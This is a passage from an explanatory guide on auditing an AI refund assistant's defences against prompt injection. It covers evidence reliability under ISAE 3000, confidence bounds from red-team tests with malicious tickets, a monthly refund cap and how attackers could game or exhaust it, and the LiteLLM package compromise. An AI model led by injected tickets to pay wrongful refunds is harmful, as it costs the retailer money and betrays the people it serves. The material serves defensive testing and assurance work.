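After the test, the auditor searches the network logs and the real payment ledger for anything that escaped the test environment. One search may miss incidents. Anthropic found three in its first review of about 141,000 test records, but that review missed a set of records from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth.

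## Judging the evidence and writing the finding

After testing, the auditor has to decide what the policies, screenshots, supplier statements, logs and attack results prove together. Financial auditors ask whether evidence is sufficient (there is enough of it) and appropriate (it is relevant and reliable).

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets out both ideas in its standards. ISA 500 covers evidence in audits of financial statements. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, cited here in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' national edition (2022), covers other assurance work, such as a report on the refund assistant.

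An auditor needs less evidence when its quality is high, but under ISAE 3000 a larger amount may not make up for poor quality. For example, running a public list of attacks 10,000 times would reveal very little about how the controls handle new ones.

*IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from the Australian standards board (AUASB), summarises the IAASB's proposed changes to ISA 500. Auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, whereas they now only have to consider them. The proposal lists five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. The auditor decides which of these matter for each test rather than treating them as a checklist.

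These changes are not yet in force. The IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* sets a comment deadline of 15 December 2026, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets the end of 2027 for the final text. But the five attributes already work well for evidence about AI.

### What each kind of evidence can support

| Evidence | What it can show | Main doubt | What would settle the doubt |
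|---|---|---|---|
| Security policy | What the retailer requires of its staff | Relevance: staff may not follow it | Records of staff following it |
| Screenshot of the filter switched on | One setting at one moment | Completeness: other channels and dates | The auditor reads every setting and its change history |
| Supplier's statement that the filter "blocks 99% of attacks" | What the supplier will put in writing | Bias | The attacks, counts and versions behind the figure |
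| Developer's test report | How one version handled certain attacks | Completeness: the developer may have dropped bad runs | Raw records of every run, and a partial rerun |
| Auditor's own test | How the tested version handled the auditor's attacks | Accuracy: the auditor may miscount or attack badly | A planted wrongful refund, and a baseline |
| Incident record | Harm that somebody noticed | Completeness: most harm may go unnoticed | Refunds in the ledger, traced back to their tickets |

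Evidence can be reliable but have little relevance to the claim being tested. A signed, current policy provides almost no evidence that the filter stopped an attack in March, even though it is excellent evidence that the retailer has a policy.

ISAE 3000 includes some rough rules about reliability. Evidence is usually more reliable if it comes from outside the organisation, if the auditor obtained it directly, or if it is documented rather than recalled from memory. The standard also includes exceptions, such as an outside source that is not knowledgeable or objective. For example, a supplier's brochure comes from outside the retailer, but it may not be objective because the supplier wants to sell the filter.

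Under the same standard, consistent evidence from different sources ordinarily gives more assurance than each item alone. The auditor has to check that the sources are independent. If the 99% figure appears in the brochure, the retailer's risk register and the engineer's answer, the engineer may have taken it from the brochure and entered it in the register.

The auditor may also ask senior managers for a written statement that they have disclosed every known weakness. This statement is necessary evidence but never enough by itself, and receiving it doesn't reduce the other audit work needed. A refusal to provide it is also evidence.

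### Six questions about one control

The auditor can reach a conclusion about a control by asking these questions in order.

1. **Could the control meet its objective if it worked as intended?** If not, as with a filter that never reads attachments, the auditor reports a design failure and can skip the rest.
2. **Was the attacker strong enough for the loss at stake?** If not, the auditor runs a stronger test or limits the conclusion to the attacks used, as in "resisted 200 published attacks".
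3. **Is the upper confidence bound below the tolerable rate?** If not, the control has either failed or not yet shown that it works. The lower bound, explained below, separates the two.
4. **Did the tested system match production?** If not, the result describes a different system. The auditor retests, unless the difference could not have mattered, such as another logo on the chat page.
5. **Does the evidence cover the whole period?** If not, the conclusion covers only the months with evidence, and the auditor marks the others "not tested".
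6. **Did somebody without a stake in the result run the test?** If not, the auditor treats the report as the tester's own statement until an independent person has rerun part of it.

Fixed rules in ordinary software don't need the third question, because one wrongful payment shows a fault.

For everything else, the auditor should also calculate a lower confidence bound, which is the lowest true rate reasonably compatible with the results. Suppose 20 of 200 independent attacks succeed. The lower bound is about 7%, so the control has clearly failed a 2% limit. If three of 200 succeed, the lower bound is about 0.4% and the upper bound is about 3.8%. The true rate could be on either side of the limit, so the result is inconclusive. The retailer misses its pass mark in both cases, but it may only need to test more attacks in the second case, whereas the first result shows that it needs a better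 control.

ISAE 3000 similarly warns about narrow margins. If the criteria permit a 10% error rate and an auditor measures 9%, the auditor may need to do more work because the true rate could exceed 10%.

When the evidence is insufficient, auditors can extend the work or try a different procedure. If neither is feasible, they cannot form a conclusion, even if they have found no problems.

### The refund assistant before the cap

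Before each release, the retailer uses an automated search to refine 30 attack designs against the new version, then runs each finished design ten times. The auditor repeated this test in October, and none of the 300 tickets produced a wrongful refund. The upper bound on the rate of wrongful refunds in this test is 5.3%, after accounting for the tendency of runs of the same design to end the same way.

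On 1,000 malicious tickets a month, that bound allows up to 53 wrongful refunds, or $2,650, against a tolerance of $1,000. The $2,650 is an upper bound, not a forecast of losses. No attack worked and the lower bound is zero, so the assistant may be well within the tolerance, but the test was too small to show it.

The other answers are mostly favourable. The filter reads tickets and attachments, the search adapted its attacks to the filter, the tested configuration matched the live one, and the auditor had nothing to gain from either result. But the retailer changed models on 1 July, the provider has withdrawn the old model, and nobody kept usable tests of it. The auditor therefore records January to June as "not tested".

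The retailer could pay for a new test with more attack designs. It decides instead to limit what a successful attack can cost.

### Adding a monthly cap

On 1 December the retailer adds a rule to the gateway. Automatic refunds may total no more than $1,000 in a calendar month, and any request that would push the total over that limit goes to a person.

The auditor tests the rule in the copy by sending requests straight to the gateway:

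- With $960 already paid, the gateway should pay a $40 refund and then hold a request for one cent.
- With $950 already paid, two requests for $50 arrive at the same moment. The gateway should pay exactly one.
- Refunds through chat, email and the store-credit function should all count towards the same total.
- If the database that keeps the total goes offline, the gateway should hold every request.
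- Neither the assistant's login nor an ordinary engineer's should be able to raise the cap or reset the total.
- When the test clock passes midnight on the last day of the month, the total should reset once.

Any payment above the cap is a failure. The risk owner should also know that an attacker could take $1,000 just before the monthly reset at midnight and another $1,000 just after it. That is $2,000 in a few minutes, yet it stays within the limit for each calendar month. Capping the total over any 30-day period would prevent this.

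If the cap passes its test, wrongful automatic refunds can't exceed $1,000 a month, even if every attack succeeds. The auditor can then conclude that the retailer has kept automatic losses within its tolerance since 1 December. The tolerance is still $1,000 and a new control now enforces it, so the retailer has not changed the pass mark to fit the result. The conclusions about the filter and about July to November stay the same.

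The cap also limits honest refunds, because the gateway can't distinguish them from wrongful ones and has to count both. If the assistant normally pays 500 honest refunds a month, averaging $20, these alone would use up the cap in about three days. The other 450 customers would have to wait for a person to handle their refunds, which at $4 each would cost the retailer $1,800 a month in staff time. That is more than the $1,650 by which the bound exceeded the tolerance.

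The cap may still be worth the money. The 5.3% applies only to attacks like those in the test, and without the cap a much better attack could have cost up to $50,000 a month. But attackers can also exhaust the cap deliberately. If they obtained two $50 refunds from each of ten accounts on the first of the month, every honest customer would have to wait until the next month for a refund.

A narrower cap would do less harm. The gateway could exempt refunds, such as those for lost parcels, that it can confirm from the delivery company's records. If 400 of the 500 honest refunds qualified, the rest would total $2,000, and only about 50 customers would have to wait. The auditor would then need to test whether a customer can fake the confirmation.

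Refunds that a person approves don't count towards either cap, so the total loss also depends on how often approvers accept wrongful requests. Refund caps also don't reduce the risk that the assistant reveals somebody's address.

### The finding in full

An audit finding sets out what the auditor found, what should have been true, why the two differ and why it matters. A finding about an AI control also needs to describe the evidence and its limits, because the result depends heavily on how the auditor obtained it. The retailer's finding could read as follows.

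- **Condition:** From 1 July to 30 November, the retailer had not shown that its assistant kept wrongful refunds within the approved limit. None of 300 malicious tickets produced a wrongful refund in October, but they came from only 30 attack designs. The result is compatible with a success rate of up to 5.3%.
- **Criterion:** The retailer's acceptance criteria under control AIS-05 require a 95% upper bound below 2%. The finance director approved this figure in January, based on a tolerable loss of $1,000 a month.
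- **Cause:** The release test specifies 300 runs but sets no minimum number of distinct attack designs large enough to meet the criterion. Until 1 December, the gateway also had no limit on total refunds.
- **Effect:** At 1,000 malicious tickets a month, the test does not rule out 53 wrongful refunds, worth $2,650. This is not an estimate of actual losses.
- **Evidence:** The auditor ran the test and kept every ticket, gateway decision and ledger entry. The configuration hash matched the live assistant's. The same search with the filter off produced attacks that worked in 48 of 300 trials, so it could find weaknesses. Change records show no other relevant change from July to December.
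- **Limits:** The bound assumes a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same design. It covers attacks through the web ticket form, of the kinds that the search could produce. The auditor did not test the email channel or the model in use before July.

The OWASP testing guide also calls for the steps to reproduce each successful attack and how often it worked. The engineers need these, but a copy for customers should leave out the attack text.

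Under control A&A-06 of the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix, the retailer needs a plan for correcting the finding. Following the control's audit steps, the auditor looks for an owner, dates, the current status, proof of completion and a check of the fix after deployment. The auditor can record the cap as a tested fix for the excess loss from automatic refunds, but should leave the item about the release test open until the retailer has added more designs.

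By contrast, the finding "guardrails are in place to protect against prompt injection" would be equally true of an assistant that paid out on every second attack. It doesn't identify the control, the attacks or the dates, and no engineer could act on it. "Testing found no successful attacks" is better, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the result is consistent with 53 wrongful refunds a month. Under ISAE 3000, a phrase such as "in substantial compliance" is an inadequate description of the criteria because it may mislead readers.

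Overstating a finding is just as wrong. An auditor who wrote that the assistant "is vulnerable to prompt injection and loses $2,650 a month" would be reporting an attack nobody had demonstrated and a loss nobody had observed.

### A verdict or a rate

ISAE 3000 requires a conclusion, but OWASP calls for rates rather than a single pass or fail, because models don't behave the same way every time.

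There is a good case for giving a verdict, because few buyers could judge whether 5.3% is acceptable or would know to ask about the correlation between runs. If the report gave only rates, a salesperson could describe any of them as excellent. A verdict also makes the auditor accountable for a judgement.

An assistant with a bound of 1.9% and one with a bound of 0.1% both pass a 2% limit, but a buyer with more to lose than the retailer would care about the difference. People also tend to keep relying on a pass after the tested model version has been replaced.

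The form of the engagement settles some of this.

| Form | What the auditor reports | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | An opinion on whether the controls met the criteria | Gateway rules, and attack tests large enough to give a clear result |
| Limited assurance | Whether anything came to the auditor's attention that suggests they did not | An early review with modest stakes |
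| Agreed-upon procedures | The tests and their results, with no conclusion | A buyer who can interpret the rates |

Agreed-upon procedures fall outside assurance altogether, so a supplier that presents such a report as an auditor's approval is misdescribing it.

A limited assurance conclusion that "nothing came to our attention" reads the same whether the auditor tried ten copied attacks or experts spent a month testing. ISAE 3000 therefore calls for a more detailed summary of the work in a limited assurance report than in a reasonable assurance report.

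The best report for the retailer would give a verdict against the agreed criterion, along with the rate, bound, attacks, version and dates. The standard allows this in what it calls a long-form report. It also prohibits auditors from issuing a symbol without a readily available written report, so a security badge on the retailer's website should link to that report.

An auditor can qualify an opinion by stating that the controls met the criteria except in a specified respect. A qualified opinion would suit the finding for July to November if most of the retailer's controls passed. An adverse opinion would be right if 20 of 200 attacks had succeeded and refunds were the main subject of the audit. For January to June, the auditor could disclaim an opinion on resistance to injection, which means declining to give one for lack of evidence.

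### When the tester sells the defence

A company that sells a filter has an incentive to test it leniently. It can do so without falsifying anything, by choosing old attacks, stopping the search for successful attacks early, or reporting only the languages in which the filter does well. A company that sells attack testing has the opposite incentive, since alarming results bring in customers.

Such testers may still know the product better than anyone else, and ignoring their work would waste good evidence. ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to consider an expert's objectivity and suggests asking about financial interests, business relationships and other services. Some conflicts are too serious for any safeguard. This may be the case when the expert played a significant part in preparing the information under audit. If the filter's seller ran the test, the auditor should choose the attacks, keep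 the raw records, count the refunds from the ledger and have someone else repeat part of the search.

Accountants face a similar problem with SOC 2 reports on companies' controls. Many companies prepare for these reports using software platforms, some of which also refer customers to auditors. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, has ethics rules for auditors who have business arrangements with a platform while examining its customers. An auditor's independence may also be in doubt if the platform promises favourable outcomes or the auditor accepts an unrealistic deadline, according to the same journal's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*.

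Identical testing in reports for different clients is a warning sign that is easy to check for. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes May 2026 guidance for people who inspect audit firms. These reviewers may compare several of a firm's reports, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Work that ignores each client's risks breaches professional standards. The retailer's auditor can make the same comparison if the filter's seller will share anonymised reports for other customers. A report for a shop whose AI application pays refunds shouldn't contain the same 300 attacks as one for a bank whose application only answers questions.

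### A certified product that failed

LiteLLM is widely used software that passes an application's requests to different AI models. TechInformed reports that its website advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification. On 24 March 2026, two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. They contained code designed to steal passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

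The company's early evidence suggested that the attacker had bypassed the official release process and uploaded the packages directly. The company believed the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner it ran in that process.

Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that Delve, a compliance start-up, had handled both certifications. In *Delve*, an anonymous writer called deepdelver had already accused the start-up of producing fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them. Delve denied issuing fake reports and said that only independent licensed auditors give the final opinions. According to TechInformed, Delve later offered its customers free repeat audits.

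The attack doesn't prove the accusation, or even that LiteLLM's audits were poor, because a SOC 2 report can be accurate about the controls and months it covers but leave out the route an attacker later takes. An auditor could have tested this route by using a maintainer's login to publish a harmless package to a test repository outside the release process. If the upload succeeded, anyone who stole the login could have bypassed that process's safeguards.

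LiteLLM's customers could protect themselves by fixing the version of the software they installed. Those who used its official Docker image, a ready-made package of the software, were unaffected because the image fixed the exact version of each component. Customers whose systems were set to install the latest version could receive the malicious one during the attack. If the retailer's assistant depends on software like this, its auditor should read the supplier's certificate and then check whether the retailer's build files fix the version.
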